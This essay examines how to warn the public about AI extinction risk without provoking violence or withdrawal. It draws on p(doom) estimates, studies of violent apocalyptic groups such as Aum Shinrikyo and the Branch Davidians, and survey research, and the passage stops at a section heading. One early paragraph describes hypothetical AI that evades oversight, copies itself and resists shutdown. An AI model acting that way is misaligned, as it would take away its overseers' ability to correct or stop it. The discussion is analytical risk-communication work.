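# Communicating catastrophic AI risk without encouraging apocalyptic violence

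## The problem and the terms

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Some people also use the term for a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people who build and study AI take this possibility seriously, and a growing number say so in public. Scholars of movements that expected the end of the world have found that the expectation sometimes leads to violence and more often leads people to drop out of ordinary life or wait passively, though usually it does none of these. The problem for anyone who wants to warn about AI is how to tell people that they may all die without pushing a few of them toward violence or a larger number toward giving up.

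### Extinction risk and p(doom)

The best-known warning is a single sentence from 2023 that places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls the executives' signatures paradoxical.

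People who warn of AI catastrophe have two broad routes in mind, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Humans might use very capable AI to make biological or other weapons, or they might lose control of the AI itself. In the second case, the AI evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. Many of the worst scenarios include recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI faster than people can understand the result. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, so the warnings concern future systems. But Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

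People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, however they define it. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to make AI do what people intend, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ..." (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), which could happen with most people still alive. Christiano's claim is conditional. If companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without better methods of alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, after which most people could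 die. These are three different events, and only Hubinger's figure is an estimate of extinction by a date. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions against comparing such figures directly for this reason.

Surveys have the same problem. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Since the question combines extinction with disempowerment, nobody can tell how much of either figure belongs to each. Individual estimates go as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose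 work underlies modern AI, has said 10–20%, and also that anyone who offers such a number is reporting a gut feeling.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) focuses on extinction rather than global catastrophe in general because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. That is a good reason for speakers to say "extinction" when they mean it and to use another word otherwise.

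These warnings come from academics such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and from company heads, employees and campaigners, some of whom are former employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) noted that several executives have lately endorsed slowing development on safety grounds. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, caused widespread public alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the campaigner Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He later decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people who could explain it to the public.

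### Apocalyptic belief

Apocalyptic belief is the expectation, religious or secular, that God or people will soon bring the present world to an end. "Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for revelation and only later came to mean cataclysm. It is hard to predict what someone will do from an apocalyptic belief alone. *Apocalypticism* (2021), from the research centre CenSAMM, lists revolutionaries, reactionaries, pacifists, quietists and advocates of violence among those who have found apocalyptic ideas useful. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes belief in the end of the world as surprisingly common across North America.

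Millennialism is belief in an imminent transition to a collective state of well-being. Catastrophic millennialism holds that this transition will come through disaster. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) sets out a typology by Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion, which also includes an "avertive" type, the belief that people can avoid a coming catastrophe if they respond in the right way. Most public warnings about AI are closest to the avertive type, since the speakers want governments or companies to act. But the fit with millennialism is loose, because catastrophic millennialists expect some people to be saved and a better world to follow, while people who fear extinction expect no one to be left. Much of what scholars know about violence comes from groups that expected a better world, so their findings may not fully apply to people who fear extinction.

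Withdrawal means leaving ordinary life, institutions or plans because one expects the end. Quietism means waiting for the end without trying to hasten, prevent or fight it. The two often go together, but a quietist may keep a job and pay into a pension, and a group that has withdrawn to a remote compound may be arming itself. James Hughes, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), describes many Christian premillennialists, who expect terrible times before Christ's return, as quietists. They think that humans cannot change the timing or the outcome, and that believers can only save souls in the meantime.

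Calling a belief apocalyptic describes its form and doesn't settle whether it is true. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues instead that AI warnings resemble the prophecies of earlier ages, and infers that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But the resemblance is evidence about how people tell stories, not about how machines behave. Hughes points out that apocalyptic anxiety was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A warning that works can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Hughes discusses the Year 2000 bug, a fault in how old software stored dates. Some people bought generators and guns, hundreds of thousands of engineers rewrote code, and then nothing much happened. Many analysts credit the engineers, though how much of the spending was necessary remains controversial.

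The record of failed prophecy should still make speakers careful. Hughes advises them to ask whether they are ignoring alternative analyses that would undercut their gloom or their sense of mission.

A warning about AI differs from a prophecy in that it rests on arguments other people can check. A prophet appeals to revelation, which outsiders cannot inspect. The case for extinction risk is a series of claims about what AI systems can do, what they will tend to do and how well people can control them, and a doubter can dispute any of these. Klainerman, a sceptical mathematician, doubts the claims about self-improvement. He argues that present systems get better only at objectives that humans supply, and that nobody has explained how such a process would invent new conceptual frameworks, let alone at an accelerating pace. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026),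 also by a mathematician, describes the debate in layers, with the objections that first come to mind at the bottom, then the standard rejoinders, then the rejoinders to those, and so on. Gowers's own main objection in early 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. He now places his arguments from that period in the bottom layer, and he remains too uncertain to urge a position on anyone.

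Claims about extinction from AI can be checked only in part, because nobody can test extinction by trial and the final probability is, as Hinton admits, partly a feeling. If someone hears "10%" from a famous scientist and believes it without being able to weigh the argument, they hold that belief much as a follower holds a prophecy. The study of apocalyptic movements is therefore relevant to AI even if every premise of the argument is sound.

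### Two duties

A person who believes that AI may kill everyone has a duty to warn others truthfully, without exaggerating or understating the risk. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their phrasing for the press "to sound sensible". Critch and Krueger caution that too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable would teach the public to stop listening. They also cite research suggesting that climate scientists understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and they want to know whether AI researchers feel able to state their views honestly.

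Anyone who warns of catastrophic AI risk also has a duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm through how they warn. The harm could be an attack, or a student abandoning a degree because there seems to be no future in which to use it. How they warn includes their choice of words and audience, whom they name, and what they suggest people do.

The duties usually agree, since an exaggerated warning breaches both. They conflict when the honest belief is terrifying. Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. A speaker who believes that and says 3% will frighten fewer people, but only by lying to them. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) asks AI leaders to be transparent about risk while avoiding "doomerism", and to base their account on facts rather than fear. This advice is sensible,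 but it doesn't help someone who thinks the facts are frightening.

One partial solution is to let the first duty determine the content of the estimate and the second determine nearly everything around it. This works less well for questions of blame. It may be true that a particular firm is adding to the danger, but Hughes predicted in 2008 that violence would follow whenever believers gave particular scientists or firms a special role in the end of the world, as it did when Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, singled out specific engineers. Hughes preferred to talk about regulating whole fields. The two duties conflict in such cases, and a speaker has to weigh how much naming the firm adds to the warning.

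### Cause, chance and citation

After an attack, people argue over whether warnings were to blame, and they tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

- **The message caused the attack.** Without it, this person would not have attacked. To show this, one has to know what the attacker would otherwise have done.
- **The message raised the chance of an attack.** Among people who heard it, violence is likelier than it would have been had they not. To show this, one has to compare similar people who did and did not hear the message, or find some good substitute for that comparison.
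- **The attacker cited the message.** For this it is enough to read what the attacker wrote or said.

None of these establishes the others. An attacker may quote a book he picked up after deciding to attack, and a message may raise the chance of violence by someone who never mentions it. Even proof that a message raises the chance of violence doesn't show that it caused a particular attack. Suppose a message doubled the probability that a listener would attack, from one in ten million to two in ten million, and never deterred anybody. Half of the attacks by listeners would have happened without it, but the doubling alone wouldn't show which ones.

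Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, moves among all three. She writes that apocalyptic rhetoric "may be worsening" a trend of violence, which is a claim about chance. She also writes that the suspect's mindset "led him to" the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, which is a claim about cause. Her evidence is largely what the suspect said and wrote about AI ending the human race, which shows what he believed but not where he got the belief or what he would have done without it. She may well be right about the trend, but one suspect's statements cannot settle it.

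The distinction affects what a speaker ought to do. Blame for a past attack depends heavily on whether the speech caused it, which is often impossible to prove, but a speaker deciding what to say next needs only a reasonable judgement of how likely their words are to contribute to violence.

### Other grievances against AI

People have many reasons to be angry about AI besides the risk of extinction. Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before fear of extinction became mainstream. People may also resent surveillance. These grievances mostly concern harm to particular people, now or soon, whereas extinction would affect everyone, so fear of it can make any lesser harm look small.

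Accounts of "anti-tech violence" often put all of this in one category. The trend that Abrams describes covers opposition to the technology industry and to industrial society as a whole, and she includes Kaczynski, who carried out bombings for nearly twenty years with the aim of bringing down modern technology in general. The broad category suits many purposes, since a company guarding its staff has little reason to care which grievance an intruder holds. But it is misleading for deciding how to talk about extinction. If a man burns a data centre because of his electricity bill, a more careful statement of p(doom) would not have stopped him, and his case should not count as evidence about such statements. People can also have several motives, and early reports of motives are often wrong, so in some cases the motive should be recorded as unknown.

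Anyone who decides to speak must then make several choices, and the evidence on violence should inform each of them. That evidence covers why some apocalyptic groups turned violent, what surveys show about individual believers, and what has happened so far in cases linked to fear of AI. The first choices are how to word the probability and then the timeline in the warning itself. The speaker must next decide what to tell people they can do, and how to describe the developers while rejecting violence against them. An organiser must also decide how to run a community of worried people and how to notice when a member is in trouble. The last choice, best made in advance, is what to say after an attack.

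## Why some apocalyptic groups turn violent and most do not

In *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, Catherine Wessinger (2000) examined why a few apocalyptic groups became violent, comparing cases from Jonestown in 1978 to Heaven's Gate in 1997. She came to think that violence usually grows out of interactions between a group and the people around it, and that neither apocalyptic belief nor the leader's state of mind could explain it alone.

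Wessinger's main tool is the concept of an ultimate concern, the goal that matters most to a group and that it will not give up. Most people will change even their dearest goals if their lives are at stake, but many members of the groups she studied would sooner kill or die. For the residents of Jonestown, a settlement of American socialists in the jungle of Guyana, the ultimate concern was keeping their community together. For the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, it was building a Buddhist kingdom that would follow the end of the present world. To understand a violent episode, Wessinger looks for what endangered the group's ultimate concern.

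### Three patterns

Wessinger sorts violent cases by who started the violence and why. In what she calls a fragile group, the members start it to save a failing goal. The trouble usually begins inside the group, when the leader promises something impossible or falls ill, or when people begin to leave. Relatives, reporters or officials then start asking questions, which the members see as persecution because they already divide the world into good and evil. If they conclude that the goal is failing, they tend to give up on saving outsiders and focus on their own salvation. Violence can then seem the only way to preserve the goal, and they may use it against critics, members who want to leave, or themselves.

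Jonestown went through all of this. Its leader, Jim Jones, was addicted to drugs, the settlement was struggling to support itself, and important members had defected. When US congressman Leo Ryan visited and left with several more defectors, men from the settlement shot him and four others dead. The residents then killed their children and themselves. In all, 909 people died at the settlement.

An assaulted group is one that outsiders attack because they think it is dangerous, whether or not they are right. Wessinger's main example is the Branch Davidians of Texas. She says such cases are not rare and counts the 1890 massacre of a Lakota band at Wounded Knee among them.

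Revolutionary groups teach believers to overthrow the present order by force, and they have killed by far the most people. Wessinger's *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024) includes Nazi Germany, Mao's Great Leap Forward and the Khmer Rouge among them. All three believed in progress, which surprised her because she had at first assumed that such movements would be peaceful. With these examples included, the category is very broad, and it's doubtful how much anyone can learn about a religious commune from the Khmer Rouge.

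In the same essay she returns to avertive belief, the type closest to public warnings about AI. Some believers have tried to prevent the catastrophe by chanting or praying the rosary. But she also includes the Nazis in this category, because they told themselves that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. A movement that hopes to prevent disaster can therefore still turn violent, depending largely on what its members think prevention requires.

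The patterns overlap, and a group can move from one to another within hours. Because the patterns classify violence after it has happened, they are more useful for understanding past cases than for predicting new ones.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo combined a domineering leader, coercion and a doctrine that permitted killing. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, claimed to be a fully enlightened Buddha with infallible powers of prophecy. He told his followers that they could prevent Armageddon by recruiting enough monks and nuns, but he set a target they had no hope of reaching. He then predicted that Armageddon was near. After that, his credibility, and with it everyone's salvation, depended on a catastrophe happening.

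Aum's violence was first directed at its own members. Asahara demanded harsh ascetic exercises, including immersion in very hot or very cold water, and one follower died, probably by accident. Members later murdered someone who wanted to leave. Any police inquiry might now uncover these deaths and so threatened the whole group. Its leaders confined, drugged and tortured people who tried to leave, killed many of them, and later murdered outside critics. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing twelve people and injuring more than 5,000.

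By then the group had a religious justification for killing, since it taught that anyone who rejected Asahara as guru deserved to die. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, gives this doctrine more weight than Wessinger does. In his account, followers learned to see murder as a kindness that sent the victim to a better rebirth, and eventually to see destroying the world as a way of saving it. If Lifton is right, a group with such a doctrine is dangerous even when nobody is threatening it.

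People also disagree about the motive for the subway attack. Wessinger thinks the leaders wanted to stop a large police raid, so she classes Aum as fragile, although it planned to overthrow the Japanese government. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), a short threat assessment written in 1999, says that Aum hoped to start a world war and so fulfil its prophecy. The timing of the attack favours Wessinger's view, but she agrees that Aum developed its weapons for a revolution, so the raid at most explains why members used them when and where they did.

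Asahara needed the help of Aum members, including scientists, police officers and former soldiers. Wessinger stresses that a leader becomes totalitarian only with willing helpers.

### Waco and Montana

The Branch Davidians were a Bible-centred community living outside Waco, Texas. They believed God had given their leader, David Koresh, the ability to interpret the prophecies of Revelation, and they expected "Babylon", the corrupt power of this world, to attack them. On 28 February 1993, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) tried to burst into their home with warrants to arrest Koresh and search for illegally converted guns. Four agents and six Davidians died in the shooting. The FBI then took over and besieged the building for the rest of a 51-day standoff.

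Outside pressure had made members at Jonestown despair of their goal, but at Waco it made the Branch Davidians surer of theirs, because Koresh had predicted this kind of attack. Negotiators still got 21 children and 14 adults out in the first 24 days. But Wessinger reports that whenever adults came out, the FBI's tactical team punished the people still inside by turning off the electricity, shining spotlights at the building all night, blasting noise at it and wrecking the Davidians' cars with tanks. Anyone thinking of leaving could see that their friends would be punished for it.

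The Davidians thought they were living through the Fifth Seal, a passage in Revelation where the faithful who have already died for God must wait "a little season" until others join them. In a radio broadcast meant for the people inside the compound, two Bible scholars, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, argued from the text that the wait would last longer than a few months, so Koresh had time to come out and teach from prison. On 14 April Koresh wrote that he would surrender once he had finished a commentary on the Seven Seals. Two days later he said the first part was done. Wessinger says the FBI did not tell Janet Reno, the attorney general, about this promise when she asked whether there was any reason to keep waiting.

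On 19 April the FBI attacked the building with tanks and tear gas. A fire broke out about six hours later, and 76 people died, 22 of them children aged thirteen or younger. Wessinger now thinks it likely that the Davidians lit the fire themselves. They had a prophecy of baptism by fire, and Koresh may have taken the gassing of mothers and children as its sign. If so, the group changed from an assaulted group to a fragile one in its last eighteen minutes.

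Her account is very critical of the FBI. John Danforth's official inquiry, which reported in 2000, blamed Koresh and some of his followers. Koresh had also broken an earlier promise to come out, so nobody can be sure he would have kept this one.

Three years later the FBI faced the Freemen, an armed group in Montana whose doctrine was more openly violent. They followed Christian Identity, a white supremacist religion, and hoped that a battle with federal agents would start a second American Revolution. This time the FBI consulted scholars, including Wessinger and the political scientist Michael Barkun. The scholars advised it to keep the siege low-key, use go-betweens who understood the group's beliefs, and offer terms that the Freemen could accept without abandoning their ultimate concern. After 81 days the Freemen gave themselves up, and nobody had died. They saw this as taking their fight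 into the federal courts rather than surrendering.

The two sieges differed in more than the FBI's conduct. Ten people were already dead when the FBI took charge at Waco, and the Freemen had no messiah whose prophecies they needed to fulfil. The authorities also cut off the Freemen's electricity, which Wessinger admits may have helped. She advised on the Freemen siege, which she praises, so she isn't a neutral judge of it. Still, the Freemen had a revolutionary doctrine, unlike the Branch Davidians at Waco, and they all came out alive.

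Barkun's conclusion is somewhat at odds with hers. *Millenarianism and Violence* (Zitrin, 1998) reports that he borrowed an idea from research on British youth gangs, that punishing a deviant group can make it more deviant, which brings more punishment. He concluded that the authorities should be either exceptionally tolerant or harsh enough to break the movement, because anything in between makes matters worse. Waco supports his view, since negotiators were coaxing people out while the tactical team punished those who stayed. But the approach to the Montana siege was arguably also in between, and it worked.

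In the months before the Waco raid, former members of David Koresh's group and other opponents warned of another mass death like Jonestown. The sociologist John R. Hall argued that these warnings helped persuade the ATF to plan a surprise raid, so people who feared a mass death may have helped cause one. Police could likewise help provoke violence if they came to treat critics of AI as potential terrorists.

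### Withdrawal and waiting

In March 1997, thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves near San Diego. By then they had taken new names, given up sex, cut themselves off from the outside world and stopped looking for converts. They regarded most other people as "plants" with no souls. Their teachers, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Lu Nettles, had told them they were turning their human bodies into immortal extraterrestrial ones and that a flying saucer would land to collect them. The saucer never came, and they decided they could still reach heaven if they left their bodies behind.

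They did not think of this as suicide. Their website carried a statement against suicide, which it redefined as turning against the Kingdom of Heaven. Outsiders can therefore find a group's language reassuring when it means something quite different to members.

Heaven's Gate was not besieged, but Wessinger says that its members took the slightest criticism as persecution, and that hostile press coverage in the mid-1970s contributed to Applewhite's decision to lead the group's suicide more than twenty years later. This stretches the idea of persecution a long way, since nearly every unusual group has had some bad press and almost anything could be explained by it. Hall separated groups that go to war with the world from groups that try to escape it through death, and the second type seems to describe Heaven's Gate better.

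Jehovah's Witnesses, by contrast, have expected the end for well over a century and stayed peaceful, even after several expected dates passed. They believe that God will destroy the present order at Armageddon and that their task is to preach until he does. They refuse to fight in wars. Most hold ordinary jobs and live among people who don't share their faith. They did not take up arms even when Nazi Germany imprisoned thousands of them and executed hundreds, many for refusing military service.

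Jehovah's Witnesses have remained peaceful despite suffering far more persecution than Heaven's Gate did, which is hard to explain if persecution simply causes violence. Wessinger argues that persecution is most dangerous when it makes a group despair of its goal. This can explain the Witnesses, who believe that no government can stop God from bringing about Armageddon. But the same was true of the Davidians at Waco, where persecution also confirmed what believers expected. The difference is that the Davidians had guns and thought that God might require them to fight.

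Preaching to outsiders probably also helps keep apocalyptic groups peaceful. Dick Anthony and Thomas Robbins, whose work Zitrin reviews, suggest that groups become more dangerous when they stop recruiting and start watching their own members. People who want to win converts have to make sense to outsiders, which keeps the group in contact with how others see the world.

Waiting peacefully for the end of the world can also harm believers. For decades, the leaders of Jehovah's Witnesses discouraged young members from going to university, in part because they thought little time was left. This kind of harm may affect many more believers than violence does, and people who worry only about violence would miss it.

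### Earth First!

Earth First! is a closer parallel to people who fear AI. Dave Foreman and other disillusioned conservationists founded the American environmental movement in 1980. Its members expected a "biological meltdown" that would wipe out many species, perhaps including humans. They had scientific reasons for their fear, though many also regarded wilderness as sacred.

Lee (1995), in *Earth First!*, used the movement to separate two kinds of belief. In her terms, millenarians look forward to the better community that will follow the catastrophe. Apocalyptics care about the catastrophe itself and about what they must do before it comes, and they may not expect any humans to survive. (Her "apocalyptic" is narrower than the usual sense, which covers both.)

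By the late 1980s Earth First! had two factions. Dave Foreman's faction cared above all about biodiversity. It had given up on improving human nature and wanted to save as much wilderness as possible before industrial civilization destroyed itself. The other faction, whose best-known organizer was Judi Bari, also wanted social justice and believed that education could produce a society fit to live in after the collapse. The factions split in 1990.

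Some people in both factions practised or defended sabotage, such as driving spikes into trees to damage sawmill blades. Lee thought the apocalyptic faction was the greater danger because its members gave human life no special status and would be harder for the police to follow once they had left the movement. She considered Bari's faction less dangerous because it still had faith in persuasion.

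In *Religion, Violence and Radical Environmentalism*, Taylor (1998) drew on extensive fieldwork to review eighteen years of radical environmental action. He found a lot of sabotage and warlike talk, but very little evidence that activists meant to injure anyone. The talk included a line about the Earth in one sabotage manual: "the people who are killing it have names and addresses". The worst incident he found was an exchange of gunfire in 1992, when a saboteur running from a fire at a wood-chip mill shot back at the owner, who escaped serious injury.

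Taylor also thought Lee had the psychology backwards. People who despair of human action have little reason to start a revolution, and many in Earth First! expected nature to decide the outcome. Lee's own book contains evidence for Taylor's view. Foreman, the leader of the supposedly more dangerous faction, later planned wildlife reserves with conservation biologists, and in 1995 he joined the board of the Sierra Club, a mainstream environmental organization. Zitrin suggests that Earth First! was able to change course because it was secular and had no scripture to reinterpret first.

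The movement also faced provocation. The FBI infiltrated it, and in May 1990 a pipe bomb exploded under Bari's car seat and disabled her. The police initially named her and her passenger, a fellow activist, as the suspects. The civil disobedience campaign she had been organizing against redwood logging still went ahead as planned that summer, with more than three thousand people taking part.

Taylor gives several mostly ordinary reasons for this restraint. Activists stayed in touch with their families and dealt face to face with loggers and forest officials, whom they occasionally liked. Anyone who tried to take command soon lost support. The movement's journal printed arguments for violence but also many against it, so readers tempted by violence saw both. Taylor also credits the drinking and self-mockery at gatherings, which made it hard to stay solemn for long. He clearly admired much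 about the activists, but another observer could check these claims.

He expected that if radical environmentalism did lead to terrorism, the attacker would be a loner with no ties to the movement. Kaczynski fits that description. He had broken with his family and with society, and the experts who examined him for the court diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. But he drew on radical environmental papers when he chose two of his victims. So even when a movement restrains its own members, its publications can still help an outsider choose a target.

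The quarrel between Taylor and Lee rests on a disagreement about who brings on the end. Taylor cites David Rapoport, a scholar of terrorism, who argued that religious groups turn to terror when they expect deliverance very soon and believe that their own violence can or must complete it. Rapoport added that ordinary restraints weaken as the stakes rise. Jeffrey Kaplan, who studied extremist religion, thought violence was more likely in groups that expect no divine rescue. Taylor replied that Earth First! was too fatalistic about human beings for this to apply. Not everyone who fears AI can make that reply, because many of them expect no rescue, think that everything is at stake, and believe that human decisions in the next few years will settle the outcome.

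### The features side by side

The table lists the features that scholars most often mention, with the outcome in the first row.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Branch Davidians | Heaven's Gate | Montana Freemen | Earth First! | Jehovah's Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Mass murder | Deaths in raid and fire | Group suicide | Peaceful end to siege | Sabotage, almost no violence against people | Lasting quietism |
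| **Imminence** | High; date moved closer | High; date moved closer | High | High | High | High, for over a century |
| **Assigned role in the end** | Survive it and found a kingdom; leaders planned to start it | Obey God, and fight or die if he wills it | Leave the Earth | Start a revolution | Save wilderness, or remake society | Preach while God acts |
| **View of outsiders** | Those who reject the guru deserve death | Agents of Babylon, but open to conversion | Mostly soulless "plants" | Jews satanic, people of colour subhuman | Workers misled, top officials to blame | Possible converts |
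| **Isolation** | Extreme; members held by force | Partial, until the siege | Extreme | High, but with outside news | Low | Partial; ordinary jobs |
| **Leadership** | Guru as the only way to salvation | Prophet, whom members checked against the Bible | Teacher as the only way to salvation | No single leader | Influential figures, no one in command | A committee |
| **Persecution** | Investigation, partly of real crimes | Armed raid and siege | Slight | Restrained siege | FBI infiltration; car bomb | Severe in some countries |

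Every group expected the end soon, so that belief alone can't explain why some killed and others didn't, though it may matter in combination with other features. Wessinger noticed that groups that feel persecuted sometimes move the expected date earlier, so an earlier date could be a symptom of trouble as much as a cause.

Persecution does not correlate neatly with violence either. Aum and Heaven's Gate were both extremely isolated, and each had a leader whom members saw as the only way to salvation. Members of both also had contempt for nearly everyone outside the group, but that can't be sufficient for violence, because the Freemen had at least as much of it. In the groups where nobody could give orders in God's name, members killed no one. That is suggestive, but with six groups and six features, several other explanations would fit just as well.

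### How far the findings carry

The main weakness of this research is that scholars chose most of the cases because something terrible had happened or nearly happened. If hundreds of peaceful groups also have strong leaders and think in terms of good and evil, those features explain much less than they seem to. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service made the problem worse by using the term "Doomsday Religious Movements" only for groups that espouse violence, and then listing the beliefs those groups share.

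Wessinger applied her method to one group that stayed peaceful, Chen Tao, a Taiwanese movement of about 150 people who had settled in Garland, Texas. Their leader, Hon-Ming Chen, announced that God would appear on television on 25 March 1998 and at Chen's house six days later. Wessinger listed ten features that worried her, including an impossible prophecy, a retreat to a place of refuge and heavy dependence on one man. She found only three that reassured her: members answered questions openly, their book condemned suicide, and the book didn't mention the television appearance. She wondered whether Chen had added the appearance to give himself a way out.

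When God did not appear on television, Chen promptly told reporters to regard the second prediction as nonsense. On the 31st he offered to let his followers stone or crucify him, and they declined. So a group with ten bad signs and three good ones did no harm. Wessinger concludes that scholars "cannot make predictions" about what a religious group will do, because people have free will and circumstances change. She also warns the police not to use her list as an excuse for aggressive action.

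Because few apocalyptic groups turn violent, even a very good checklist for predicting violence can flag mostly harmless groups. A Canadian assessment cites an estimate that about 400 groups worldwide expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. Suppose four of them were going to turn violent, and the checklist identified all four but also wrongly flagged one in ten of the others. It would flag about 44 groups, of which about 40 would be harmless. If the police then put pressure on all 44, they might provoke some of the violence they were trying to prevent.

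These features are more useful to people inside a movement, who can act on them without predicting whether their group will turn violent. Members benefit from keeping in touch with their families and being free to argue with the leader, even if the group would never have hurt anyone.

The hope of salvation, which most warnings about AI lack, also shaped how these groups reasoned about death. Heaven's Gate members died to reach a better place, and Aum's leaders killed to protect a coming kingdom. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has nowhere to escape to, so death would not save what they care about. Such a person might still die by suicide, but out of despair rather than hope of salvation.

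Wessinger's account of fragile groups applies better to AI risk. People can hold human survival as their ultimate concern and may come to believe that efforts to secure it are failing. If they also believe that only force can secure it, they are thinking much as members of her fragile groups did. Foreman's faction is the nearest precedent, since it did not hope for a chosen people to survive. It did not turn to killing, but it is only one case, and it did at least expect some of the wilderness to survive.

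All of this evidence concerns groups. It is most relevant to small, closed communities such as the Zizians, who have roots in the AI safety world and some of whose members face murder charges. It is much less useful for understanding someone who reads a warning about AI but belongs to no group.

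## What surveys and radicalization studies show about individuals

Surveys can reach people who expect the end of the world but belong to no apocalyptic group. But *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) explains that earlier researchers mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) suspected that the details of the belief would matter more.

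### Five parts of an end-of-world belief

The team developed a 25-item questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They publicly filed their hypotheses and analysis plan, then gave the questionnaire to 1,409 US adults in mid-2025. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited people by religion, so this isn't a straightforward national estimate. But StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) cites national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans think they are living in the end times, so a third is about right. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some people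 who expect the end of the world mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia.

The questionnaire measures five facets of the belief. After filling it in, each person read about one randomly chosen type of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They then rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and their support for "extreme action" against it.

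| Facet | What it measures | How people who scored higher responded to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Closeness** | How soon the end will come | Saw the risk as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| **Human cause** | Whether people will bring it about | Saw the risk as more severe, and probably supported extreme action more |
| **Divine cause** | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Supported extreme action less |
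| **Personal control** | How much influence one has over it | Tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |
| **Emotional valence** | Whether it will turn out to be good | Tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |

The "probably" is there because accounts of the study differ. Felton and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* both link belief in a human cause to support for extreme action, but Petrova links it only to perceived severity.

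According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Each figure corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is fairly large for a survey of attitudes, but it leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained.

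The three actions counted as "extreme" were devoting 10% of US GDP to the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order". Only a government could carry out the first two. The third might well involve violence, but the researchers asked whether people would support it, not whether they would hurt anyone themselves. Someone who wants to spend about $3 trillion a year on preventing pandemics counts as supporting extreme action, as does someone who wants a revolution. The results are therefore weak evidence about violence of any kind.

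The surveys are better evidence about passivity. UC Irvine reports that Billet's team found that people who thought the end was close wanted more done about current threats, whereas some earlier research had suggested that such people care less about the future. Only belief in a divine cause was associated with wanting less done. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that warnings make people passive, though people can support a policy in a survey without doing anything about it.

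The researchers could not explain why people who expected the end of the world to be good also supported drastic measures to prevent disasters. They tested whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking accounted for it, and neither did. Billet suggested to DW that people who believe they have a part to play, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress others. That may explain why they tolerate more risk, but not why they would back martial law.

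A typical warning about AI describes an end that is near, caused by humans, and bad. In this survey, people who believed the end was near or would be caused by humans tended to be more alarmed. Belief in a near end, at least, was also associated with more support for drastic measures, while belief that the end would be bad was associated with less. But only about 280 people answered questions about technological risks, a category that combined AI with disinformation, so the survey provides little evidence about AI in particular.

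The data are also correlational. Expecting the end may make people more alarmed about global risks, alarm about those risks may lead people to expect the end, or some other trait may produce both. The links remained after the team controlled for several such traits, including neuroticism and political conservatism, but a survey taken at a single time cannot rule out the others.

### The gap between attitude and act

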